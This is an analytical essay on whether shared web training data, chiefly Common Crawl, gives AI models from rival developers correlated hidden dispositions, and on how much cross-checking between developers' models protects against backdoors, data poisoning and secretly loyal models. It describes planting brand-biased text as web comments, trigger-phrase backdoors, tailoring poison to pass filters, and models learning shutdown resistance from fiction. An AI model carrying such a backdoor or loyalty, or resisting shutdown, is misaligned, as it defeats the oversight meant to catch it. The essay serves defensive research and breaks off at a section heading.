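# Shared Training Data and Correlated Hidden Dispositions in AI Models from Different Developers

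## What AI developers' training data have in common

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers train current models on trillions of tokens of example text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which introduces a collection of openly licensed text, describes the public internet as the de facto source for data at that scale. Because there is only one public internet, models from rival companies may have learned from many of the same pages, and any flaws in those pages may have reached all of the models.

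An organisation that does not fully trust one company's model can have another company's model check the first model's work. This precaution, called developer diversity here, assumes that two companies will rarely make the same mistake. How well this assumption holds depends partly on how much of their training the companies share, and at which steps.

### From web page to model

The process starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Common Crawl, a California nonprofit, has run one since 2008 and gives the results away. In 2026, it reported having about 18 staff and an archive of more than 10 petabytes, and publishing a new crawl of over two billion pages roughly once a month. The crawler cannot visit every page, so it prioritizes addresses that are few links away from the well-connected core of the web. It also follows robots.txt, the file in which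 a site's owner lists what crawlers should not visit.

This archive contains hate speech, explicit material, error messages and duplicate text, as Baack notes in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024). Before training, developers put its pages through a curation pipeline, the series of steps that turns a crawl into a pretraining corpus. A pretraining corpus is the body of text on which a model first trains.

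In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) ran sample pages through the pipeline behind Dolma 3, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. Their account gives a fair idea of how such pipelines work. Software extracts the plain text from a page's code and drops menus and other boilerplate. Simple rules then remove pages from blocklisted addresses, pages of the wrong length, and pages with too many symbols or too much repetition. A language filter keeps a page only if a classifier gives it a probability above 0.65 of being English and it contains at least two very common English words. A second classifier then scores the page for quality, and the page stays if its score passes a threshold that varies by topic. Deduplication removes copies.

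That quality score matters a great deal, and it depends on the texts that the classifier's developers chose as examples of good writing. Wikipedia is a common choice, according to Baack. For Pile-CC, an early filtered version of Common Crawl, the research group EleutherAI used pages that people had shared on Reddit and upvoted at least three times.

The developer then mixes the filtered web text with smaller, hand-picked sources such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, in proportions it chooses. Some developers also have a language model rewrite pages before using them for training.

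Pretraining teaches a model only to predict the next word in the finished corpus. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not behave as an assistant. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or agent. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists instruction examples, data for reinforcement learning (training by reward) and records of human preferences as the post-training data for its Gemini 3 Pro models. A developer can post-train the same model more than once. SpacexAI, formerly xAI, explains in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) that it made Grok 4.6 by giving Grok 4.5 more post-training, partly on anonymised records of work in the coding tool Cursor.

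Two developers that train on the same Common Crawl release share the crawl completely, because it was done only once. Developers can do their own extraction and filtering, but they often borrow other people's work. The text in Dolma 3 and in DCLM, another open corpus, was extracted with the same tool, and Baack reports that developers more often use or recreate someone else's filtered version of Common Crawl than filter the archive from scratch. Of these steps, post-training differs most clearly from one developer to the next.

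### How much of the text is the same

Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in the open corpus Dolma 3, and all of the documents in two other open corpora, DCLM and FineWeb, the second of which comes from the company Hugging Face. Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents.

These figures give the share of each corpus that comes from the archive, not the share that two corpora have in common. They also count documents, while a model learns from tokens, in proportions that the developer sets. Suppose two developers each keep one page in ten from the same crawl. About a tenth of either corpus will appear in the other if they pick at random, and all of it will if they apply identical filters. Real pairs fall between these extremes. Classifiers that reward the same sort of writing increase the overlap, and using different crawls reduces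 it. For example, Google built C4, one of the most reused filtered versions of the archive, from a single monthly snapshot, so it contains no pages that went online later.

AI developers have used the Common Crawl web archive since at least 2020, when it supplied more than 80% of the tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3, according to Baack. In 2024 the Mozilla Foundation, where Baack worked, examined 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 and found that at least 64% had trained on filtered versions of the archive. The count leaves out later models, but Common Crawl was still citing it in 2026, and no newer one seems to exist. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) calls the archive central to most AI training, mainly through derived datasets, but the works it cites for this date from 2020 to 2024.

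The archive is popular partly because it is convenient and partly because developers who want to compare their models with earlier ones have a reason to train on the same data. BigScience, a research workshop that built an open multilingual model in 2021 and 2022, included a filtered version of the archive because leaving it out would have risked "invalidating comparisons" with earlier models.

Among the largest companies, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and, later, OpenAI all had their own crawlers by the time Baack wrote. Most of the developers he counted did not, so the count is weak evidence about the models that most people use.

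### What the largest developers disclose

Until 2026, outsiders had very little information about what developers' training data have in common. The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, but *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, which Tech Policy Press published in March 2026, found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. All three have since published summaries, and the EU gained the power to enforce this requirement on 2 August 2026.

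OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists text from Common Crawl, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, also names Common Crawl and no other web archive. So at least two of the leading developers use the same archive in current models, in addition to what their own crawlers collect. Google and SpacexAI name no public dataset, and neither does Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark.

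| Developer and model | Public web archive named | Own crawler | Some other sources | Origin of synthetic (AI-written) data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Common Crawl | GPTBot | Partners' non-public data, ChatGPT and Codex users, commissioned professional work | GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6; specialised internal and third-party models |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Common Crawl | ClaudeBot | Licensed datasets, users' chats, physical texts | Unnamed models, some of them unreleased Anthropic models |
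| Google, Gemini 3 Pro family | None | Google's crawlers | Users' chats, private third-party datasets | Gemini 3 family; possibly internal models |
| Meta, Muse Spark | None | Meta's crawlers | Facebook and Instagram, licensed datasets | Unnamed models |
| SpacexAI, Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | None | xAI Web Crawler | Posts on X, licensed datasets, users' chats | Grok 4.3 and unnamed models |

The EU's template asks providers to name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data for a given type of content, according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data portal. Common Crawl therefore presumably makes up more than 3% of the public text datasets at OpenAI and at Anthropic, but its share could be almost anything above that. The blank entries for the other three companies are only weak evidence that they don't use Common Crawl, because developers have filled in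 the form loosely.

A private crawler also gives a developer's data less independence than one might expect. GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's crawler visit the same web, so a popular page that blocks none of them has a good chance of being in all three collections. The collections still differ somewhat, because a site can admit one crawler and block another, and the crawlers visit at different times. The data that distinguish developers come from sources their rivals cannot reach, such as posts on a company's own social network or its users' chats. No company in the table gives the proportion of its data that comes from each source, though SpacexAI describes publicly available internet material as the primary source for Grok 4.5.

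Synthetic data can make developers' training data either less or more alike. A developer that generates text with its own earlier models moves away from the data it shares with other developers. But OpenAI also uses third-party models for some of this work, and their text could pass those models' tendencies on to GPT-6 Astra. Figures about Common Crawl would not capture this influence.

Researchers cannot currently measure the overlap from developers' public summaries of their training data. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin reviewed the first batch in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most providers named familiar datasets such as Common Crawl without giving the version, so nobody can look up which pages the crawl contained. None listed the sites it had crawled, although the template asks for the top 10% of domain names. Bertuzzi (2025) had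 already flagged the vague wording of that requirement in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, published a month after the review, still gives only kinds of site, such as patent repositories and legal resources. To measure how much two corpora overlap, a researcher would need the crawl dates, filters and mixing proportions of both.

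Some of this is by design. Under the Act's recital 107 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", with due regard for trade secrets. It is meant for people such as copyright holders who want to exercise their rights, which they can do without knowing how two companies' filters compare.

The rest looks like reluctance. Under a grading method from Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), GPT-6 Astra's summary gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while one summary from the small French developer Pleias gets an A+ for both. By early December 2026, AIAL's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had found 80 summaries and 46 models that still lacked one. Regulatory pressure may help. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI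 providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026). More than 30 companies received them, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

Chinese developers disclose no more than American ones. In its model card for V4, DeepSeek describes the public part of its pretraining data only as information available on the internet. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* (2025) found nothing from the company on how it acquires data except scattered remarks, including one that an earlier mathematics model used text from Common Crawl.

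The leading models' web text probably overlaps substantially, because developers draw on the same web, have at least one archive in common and tend to filter for similar things. This is an inference from how developers work, and nobody outside the companies can measure the overlap.

### Hidden dispositions, planted and accidental

Shared text is a concern because flaws in it can give models hidden dispositions, which are tendencies to act in ways that the developer did not intend and that ordinary testing does not show. A model can acquire one from its training text in two ways.

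An attacker may poison training data by placing text where developers will use it, in order to change how the resulting model behaves. Graf and colleagues wrote short questions and answers that favoured one of two rival brands, such as Citroën and Renault, in a form that an attacker could post as comments under web articles. They mixed small amounts of this text into the training data of small models. The models then rated statements in favour of the chosen brand as more likely than the same statements with the names swapped. A person asking such a model for advice on cars would have little reason to suspect this bias. Other attackers may want a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model might answer normally on every subject but produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase comes up, and testers who do not know the phrase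 are unlikely to find the backdoor.

A disposition can also arise without an attacker. The web contains much fiction and commentary about AI systems that resist being switched off. A model trained on enough of it might treat resistance as normal behavior for an AI, and resist in situations that post-training didn't cover.

Overlap between corpora matters more for planted text than for stories about rebellious machines. Planted text is rare and can affect two developers' models only if it gets through both pipelines, which is more likely if the developers draw on the same crawl and apply similar filters. Stories about rebellious machines are so common that two corpora could both be full of them without sharing a single page, and even a perfect measurement of shared pages would miss that similarity.

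In both cases, one source of text can cause several systems to fail together. Post-training, private data and different filters make this less likely, and may be enough to prevent it. If shared text has given one developer's model a hidden disposition, it is unclear whether adding a second developer's model still provides protection.

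## The case for relying on different developers

Using models from several developers could protect against a hidden disposition in two ways. When one company's model checks another's work, a fault in either should show up as a disagreement. And when no single model runs everything important, a hidden aim in one can do only limited damage, even if nobody notices it.

Both hopes depend on differences between developers in filters, crawl dates, private data and post-training. Developers also employ different people, so an engineer who tampers with one company's training usually has no access to another's.

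### Who counts several developers as a safeguard

The most direct arguments for developer diversity come from writing on secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions that someone has planted in a model to make it serve a particular person or organisation, known as the principal.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider how a small group could seize power using AI that outperforms top human experts. In one scenario, a company's chief executive has AI systems build a secret loyalty into their successors, and the loyalty eventually reaches the military. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If rival projects have similar capabilities, their systems can monitor each other. A government that depends on one project has a single point of failure, because any secret loyalty or security flaw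 would be in every system it uses. They would also divide production of autonomous weapons so that no one provider's systems would be enough for a coup.

Having several weapons makers offers little protection if they all design their products with AI from one project, since that project could subvert all of the weapons. The protection depends on how many AI developers are behind the products, rather than how many suppliers sell them.

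Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, also tell governments to buy from several vendors, but do not say why. In a related recommendation, they say that tools for evaluating a model should come from an independent source, because an attacker with access to a developer's training process could compromise the monitor as well as the model. They cite an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier.

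The US government already buys from several developers. In August 2025 it signed agreements for ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*. That gives officials a choice of assistants, but the assistants don't check one another unless someone sets them up to do so.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) makes the fullest argument for cross-checking. It argues that a model is secretly loyal only if a particular principal has managed to make it so, and that one principal is unlikely to get into every leading company. If Anthropic's model is secretly loyal to somebody, OpenAI's probably isn't loyal to the same person. A government that suspects one model could therefore give Claude, Gemini and GPT the same problem and have them verify each other's answers. If one is secretly loyal, the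 other two should flag what it does differently.

The author does not extend this to misalignment, meaning unwanted aims that arise in training without an attacker. All companies face the same underlying difficulty in aligning a model. They may all fail if it is very hard, or all succeed if it is easy. One company is likely to succeed where another fails only if the difficulty is somewhere in between.

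Even for secret loyalties, the author says, cross-checking would not work if one actor compromised every leading company, or if one company got so far ahead that no other model could check its work. The author thinks the second situation is more likely than not but still considers cross-checking worthwhile.

This argument assumes that different companies have separate attackers, and depends very little on their data being different. That is reasonable if an attacker needs access to a company. But Banerjee's *Secretly Loyal AIs* lists poisoned pretraining data among the ways to install a loyalty, and anyone can put text on the public web. The essay also predicts that several states will have covert insiders at the leading companies by the time AI can automate AI research. A state that can place an insider at one company can probably try at the others, so "uncorrelated" looks too strong for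 the most capable attackers, though it is more convincing for a rogue executive.

### Programs that vote

Engineers were debating whether to rely on different developers long before language models existed. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) traces the idea to Charles Babbage, who recommended using two human computers. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification. The programs run on the same inputs, and a voter selects the majority output. Running three copies of one program would give no protection from a design fault, because every copy would contain it.

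Two versions are enough if the system can do something safe when they disagree. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much for too long. The crew then used backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. An organisation that uses one AI model to check another can similarly hold back an action if the two disagree, until a person has looked at it.

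The expected gain in reliability was large. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and fail independently, both will fail on only one input in a million. This assumes that people who work separately make unrelated mistakes.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random tests and compared the results with those of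 a well-tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times. Instead, this happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed at once.

Common teaching doesn't seem to explain the shared faults, because in a preliminary analysis every one of them turned up at both universities. Some of the mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results at the limits of a computer's precision. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, overlooked one of the two ways this can happen. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and a second program fail 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Knight and Leveson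 suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that they had tested a hypothesis about one aspect of the method, the independence of failures. Their original paper had already said that the result did not mean the method never works.

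### The mathematics of failing together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modeled why programs written by separate teams fail on the same inputs. In their model, the difficulty of an input x is θ(x), the chance that a newly written program fails on it. For any one input, the failures of separately written programs are independent, so two such programs both fail on x with probability θ(x) × θ(x).

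The dependence appears when one averages over all inputs. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs. A variance is never negative, so two programs made in the same way fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, and the two rates are equal only if all inputs are equally hard.

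Knight and Leveson's published counts show how much the variance term can matter. An average program failed on about 702 tests in a million. Two programs picked at random both failed on about 13 in a million, where independence would have given about 0.4, so nearly all of their joint failures came from the variance term. Even so, joint failures were far rarer than failures of a single program.

The formula assumes that both teams work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If method A and method B find different inputs difficult, each has its own difficulty function, and the result becomes:

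P(both fail) = (mean of θ for A) × (mean of θ for B) + covariance of the two

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and zero if the difficulties are unrelated. It is negative if inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the pair then fails together less often than if their failures were independent. This is the theoretical reason for choosing developers who work differently, since the first formula applies to two companies with the same methods, however little they communicate.

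### Two models that each fail on 5% of cases

Suppose two AI models each fail on 5% of cases. If they fail independently, both fail on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25% of cases. If their failures have a correlation of 0.3 (where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always fail together), the calculation is:

P(both fail) = 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.01675

Both models fail on about 1.7% of cases, which is nearly seven times the rate expected if their failures were independent but only a third of the first model's 5% failure rate. So when the first model fails, the second still gets the case right about two times in three.

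A correlation of this size can arise without contact between the developers. Suppose a tenth of cases are hard for both models, and each model independently fails on 41% of those and 1% of the rest. Each then fails on 5% of all cases, and both fail on about 1.7%. If a different tenth is hard for each model, both fail on only 0.09%.

| How the failures are related | Cases on which both models fail |
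|---|---|
| Both always fail on the same cases | 5% |
| Both find the same tenth of cases hard | 1.7% |
| Independent | 0.25% |
| Each finds a different tenth hard | 0.09% |

These figures may even slightly understate the value of a second model. When two models are both wrong but give different answers, their disagreement still alerts a person. Knight and Leveson's programs had fewer ways to give different wrong answers because their outputs were all true-or-false values.

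The warnings do take work to resolve. With a correlation of 0.3, exactly one of the models fails on about 6.7% of cases, and someone has to find out which one. A third model could cast a deciding vote, but voting helps only on inputs that most models get right. If each of three models has probability θ of failing on a given input, a majority fails with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. For θ = 0.3 this is about 22%, which is better than the 30% for a single model, but for θ = 0.7 it is about 78%, which is worse than the 70% for a single model.

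### Does it pay?

In *N-version design versus one good version*, Hatton (1997) concluded that several ordinary programs used together were significantly better than one excellent program, especially where failure is expensive. Hatton thought critics of N-version programming asked for too much by requiring independence, since a buyer only needs the combined programs to be more reliable than the single one.

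Knight and Leveson's own data support at least part of this. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated how often each possible group of three programs would have voted wrongly. On average, a group would have done so about 37 times per million tests, while a single program failed 698 times. If the failures had been independent, the groups would have voted wrongly only about once per million. Voting therefore cut failures by a factor of 19, which is a large gain even though shared difficulty removed most of the improvement expected from independent failures.

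*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and again found both excess joint failures and a benefit from voting.

Littlewood and colleagues questioned one part of Hatton's argument, his expectation that the advantage of voting would grow as programs improved. To simulate better programming, they removed Knight and Leveson's worst programs one at a time. The advantage fell from a factor of 19 to 7 and later rose as high as 92. In a second experiment, with 20 programs under six sets of conditions, it ranged from about 2 to 64 and tended to be smaller where the programs were more reliable. They concluded that nobody can predict whether the advantage will grow or shrink as programs improve, so nobody can promise that several versions are always the better use of money.

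That is a fair objection to Hatton's claim about cost, but it matters less for someone choosing AI models. An aircraft maker has to pay someone to write each extra program. Rival AI developers have already built their models, so a customer pays only to run a second one and deal with the disagreements. Cost aside, voting beat an average single program in all six conditions.

Aircraft makers have disagreed about using diverse software. Airbus used it in its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because separating the teams would have limited the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure caused by a software design fault in a diverse system, though they considered this weak evidence. They also noted that diversity protects a buyer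 against having picked one unusually bad product, a benefit I would not expect failure averages alone to show.

 That is close to the position of someone worried about hidden dispositions, who does not know which developer's model has one.

Two models can share a backdoor and still look independent in ordinary testing. Suppose a trigger appears in one task in 10,000, and two models otherwise fail independently on 5% of tasks. If only the first model has the backdoor, it fails whenever the trigger appears, but the second model gets about 95% of those tasks right, which exposes the backdoor. If one poisoning campaign has reached both models, both fail whenever the trigger appears. Yet the shared backdoor raises the correlation between their failures across all tasks only from 0 to about 0.002, which a tester would be unlikely to notice. Models that make many of the same everyday mistakes can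 still expose each other's backdoors if they don't share them.

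## The case that shared data or shared methods defeat that protection

Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes without copying from one another. There are two reasons to expect the same of AI models from different companies. First, the models share training text, and a flaw in that text can make several of them fail together. Second, capable models trained by similar methods may end up alike whatever text they learn from. In that case, giving each developer a separate corpus would not make the models' failures independent.

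### Shared data as a common cause

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one pathogen can destroy a whole crop if all the plants are alike. They showed that monoculture can do harm even without a shock of that sort, which is the usual worry.

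In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, they get identical rankings, and the firm that picks second may have to hire the candidate ranked second. If that firm had a separate, equally accurate ranking, its first choice would sometimes be a different person who was still available, and on average that person would be better than the second name on a shared list. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on the errors in the rankings, there is always some more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though both would do better without it.

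This result depends on competition for the same candidates, so it does not carry over to AI models that check one another. Later work also suggests that monoculture is less alarming in its original setting than it first seemed. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) shows that the loss in one kind of hiring market is limited and finds no grave risk there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) concludes that the common objections to monoculture either fail or are not decisive. For hidden dispositions, the older worry about a single pathogen matters more.

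Rival AI developers don't all run one algorithm, but their systems have parts in common. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the term to cover this. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that if deployed systems share components, such as training data or an underlying model, more people will find that every system fails them. They measured this with a ratio:

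H = (share of people whom every system fails) ÷ (product of the systems' separate failure rates)

Independent failures would give a value of 1. The earlier pair of models with a failure correlation of 0.3 would score 6.7.

To test the effect of shared data, Bommasani and colleagues used records of 1,000 German credit contracts, 21,790 American law students and 3.6 million respondents to a US census survey. They trained two or three models on each dataset to predict different things about the same person, such as employment and health insurance coverage. The models either all learned from the same people or each learned from its own sample of the same size from the same source. They tried four types of model and averaged the results over 25 trials at each sample size.

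Training models on data from the same people generally raised the ratio, with some exceptions, but left error rates almost unchanged, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy could not have told whether the models shared training data. On the census data, the effect was strongest with small samples, which weakens the case for separating corpora to restore independence. Models trained on two large samples from one population learn much the same things even if the samples have nobody in common, and pretraining corpora are enormous samples of the same web.

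The results for shared foundation models (large general models that others adapt to particular tasks) were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, some starting from the foundation model CLIP and others from scratch. The hypothesis predicted that the models trained from scratch would have the fewest joint failures, but they had the most. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that these models learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training helped the others avoid this.

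In four text-classification tasks built on the foundation model RoBERTa, joint failure was highest when the foundation model was left unchanged, as predicted. But a method that left 99.92% of its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) unchanged led to about as much joint failure as one that altered all of them. The share of parameters that models have in common therefore predicts joint failure poorly, and how each developer adapts the foundation model also matters.

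These were only small classifiers. According to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), commercial products from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft failed together more often than expected, but researchers could not say why because the companies had not disclosed their training data.

In theory, models trained on the same data should fail together more often than models trained on independent data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes failures caused by an unlucky training run, which another run on the same data may avoid, from failures caused by unrepresentative data, which every model trained on that data is likely to share. If five models each have a one in ten chance of failing on some input and were trained on independent datasets, the chance that all five fail is one in 100,000. If they share one dataset and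 the failure comes entirely from the data, that chance is one in ten.

Their example is a small group of qualified applicants who happen to be missing from the shared data, so every model rejects them. Poisoning adds text to the shared data instead of omitting it, but could similarly affect every model trained on that data.

### Why adding developers stops helping

Suppose each developer has a 2% chance of a private fault, such as tampering by an employee, and there is a 1% chance of a shared fault that affects every developer. These figures are only illustrative. For n developers:

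P(all affected) = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02ⁿ

| Developers | All affected, private faults only | All affected, with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.98% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 1.04% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 1.0008% |
| 5 | 0.0000003% | 1.0000003% |

With private faults only, the chance that all five developers are affected is about one in 300 million. The shared fault raises that chance to one in 100, and adding more developers would not lower it. It would fall only if the shared fault were less likely or if at least one developer were not exposed to it.

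The second developer is still worth having because it cuts the risk by almost two thirds. The difference between the two kinds of fault is also larger than the table shows. Five private faults would probably differ and lead the models to give different answers, whereas a shared fault can make them all give the same wrong answer.

### When an attacker chooses the input

Inputs that expose an accidental fault come up in ordinary use at some natural rate, which a tester can estimate by sampling ordinary tasks. The average agreement between two models' failures then helps estimate how often both will fail a user.

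A planted fault breaks this link because the attacker chooses the input that triggers it. A shared backdoor is hard to notice in ordinary testing even when its trigger appears in one task in 10,000, and an attacker can instead invent a phrase that nobody else would type. The measured rate of joint failure from the backdoor then stays at zero until the attacker uses the phrase and both models fail.

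Cohen and colleagues define joint failure separately for an average input and for one particular input. Joint failure can be unlikely on an average input and still be nearly certain on a particular one. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that, for attacks on finished models, each model's own score does not show how few attacks it would take to break most of a group.

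The attacker also chooses when to trigger the fault. Accidental faults tend to surface at different times, so people have a chance to repair one before the next causes trouble. Someone who has planted a backdoor can wait until several affected models guard the same system. If the models are open to the public, the attacker can try the trigger on each one beforehand to see which respond.

### Models that become alike without sharing text

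All of this assumes that shared text causes the similarity. On the convergence view, models would grow alike even without it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known form of this view. A representation is the set of numbers a model computes internally for an input, and two models have similar representations if inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other. Huh and colleagues found that representations were becoming more alike across different networks, including between models of images and models of text. They suggest that models are heading towards a shared statistical picture of reality.

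The argument is that the more tasks a model has to do, the fewer ways of representing the world will work for all of them. Larger models are better able to find those ways, and training tends to favour simple solutions. Two companies could therefore end up with similar models even if their training data had no documents in common, because both sets of data describe the same world.

The evidence for convergence seems weaker than "already overwhelming", as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes it. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes work by Gröger and colleagues, who corrected the similarity scores for chance. After the correction, most of the growth in similarity with model size disappeared on measures of overall structure, though larger models still agreed more about which inputs are close neighbours. In *From Plato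 to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the correction can cause this disappearance, so the wider question of convergence remains open.

Models with similar representations may not behave similarly either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares 16 models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems and finds that models can have similar representations but reason differently. On one common measure, untrained models with random parameters scored as more alike than trained ones, so some of the similarity comes from the design of the networks.

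There is less evidence about behaviour. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) investigated why language models give repetitive answers to open questions. They post-trained a base model from Meta on about 1,000 examples. Although one example compared time to a sandwich, the resulting model chose a river in 48% of its answers when asked for a metaphor about time. A metaphor's frequency in the pretraining text did not by itself predict which one the model would favour, and Fortier and colleagues think the repetition may come from the way all language models are trained.

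If so, each company's own post-training would mostly bring out existing habits. But the model did learn an unusual metaphor after only five to seven repetitions. The experiment also concerns one model repeating itself, and another developer's model could have a different favourite.

Models can also become more alike by training on one another's outputs. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), Vu, Reeves and Wenger trained three copies of a small language model on different subjects, then trained them for 15 rounds. When the training mix included the other models' outputs, each model improved on the others' subjects until it did about as well as the model that had first been trained on them. Models with equal scores can still make different mistakes, but Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that models trained on one teacher's outputs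 also came to share more weaknesses. OpenAI already uses other companies' models to produce some of its training data.

### Telling the two explanations apart

The two explanations predict different things, at least for accidental faults:

| Comparison | If shared text is the main cause | If capability and methods are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Similar methods, separate text | Failures become less alike | Failures stay alike |
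| Same text, different methods | Failures stay alike | Failures become less alike |
| More capable models, same overlap in text | No particular change | Failures become more alike |

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tried to separate the two causes. They trained pairs of small models on datasets that ranged from no overlap to complete overlap. To change the task but not the pictures, they also built a set of pictures of coloured shapes and digits and trained pairs of models on identical pictures with different labels. One model might learn to name the shape, for example, and the other the digit.

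Models with more overlap in training data or in task had more similar representations. Li and colleagues measured the strength of each relationship using mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are unrelated. It was 0.360 for overlap in data, 0.566 for overlap in task, and 0.747 when both rose together. The first two figures come from different datasets and mixes of models, so they don't establish that the task matters more, but they do suggest that neither kind of overlap fully explains the similarity. Language-model developers all use nearly the same task in pretraining, so separate corpora would remove only one of the two causes.

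Agreement between models is weak evidence for either explanation unless the comparison accounts for some questions being harder than others. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found that apparent excess agreement could shrink or vanish after they adjusted for this. They also found that comparing only closely related models can hide what those models share.

The convergence view is much less worrying for planted faults. An invented trigger phrase is not a feature of the world, so greater capability alone should not lead a model to learn it. A model that never trained on the poisoned data should not have the backdoor, unless it learned from the outputs of a model that does. Convergence could still help an attacker by making the same poisoned data work similarly in every model trained on it.

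### A shared source without a shared effect

The calculation's 1% floor assumes that a shared fault affects every developer. But a poisoned page in a shared crawl still has to pass each developer's filters, and its effect has to survive each developer's post-training. Even models trained on the same text can have different weaknesses. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that the set of attacks that defeat a model's safeguards depends far more on the individual pretraining run than on the data.

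Suppose, then, that the poison appears in the shared source with a probability of 1%, but takes hold in each model only half the time. Leaving private faults aside, if the five outcomes are independent:

P(all five affected) = 0.01 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03%

With ten developers, the figure falls to 0.001%, so adding developers helps again. If the poison takes hold nine times in ten, the figure for five developers is about 0.6%, so the extra models help much less.

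The assumption of independence is the weak point here too. If half of all poisoned texts got past every developer's defences and the other half got past none, each developer would still have a 50% chance of escaping, but the chance that all five were affected would also be 50%, and adding more developers would not lower it. Developers that filter for similar things are closer to this case than to the independent one, and an attacker who knows roughly what the filters select for can write text to suit them.

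## Whether one poisoning campaign can enter several training sets

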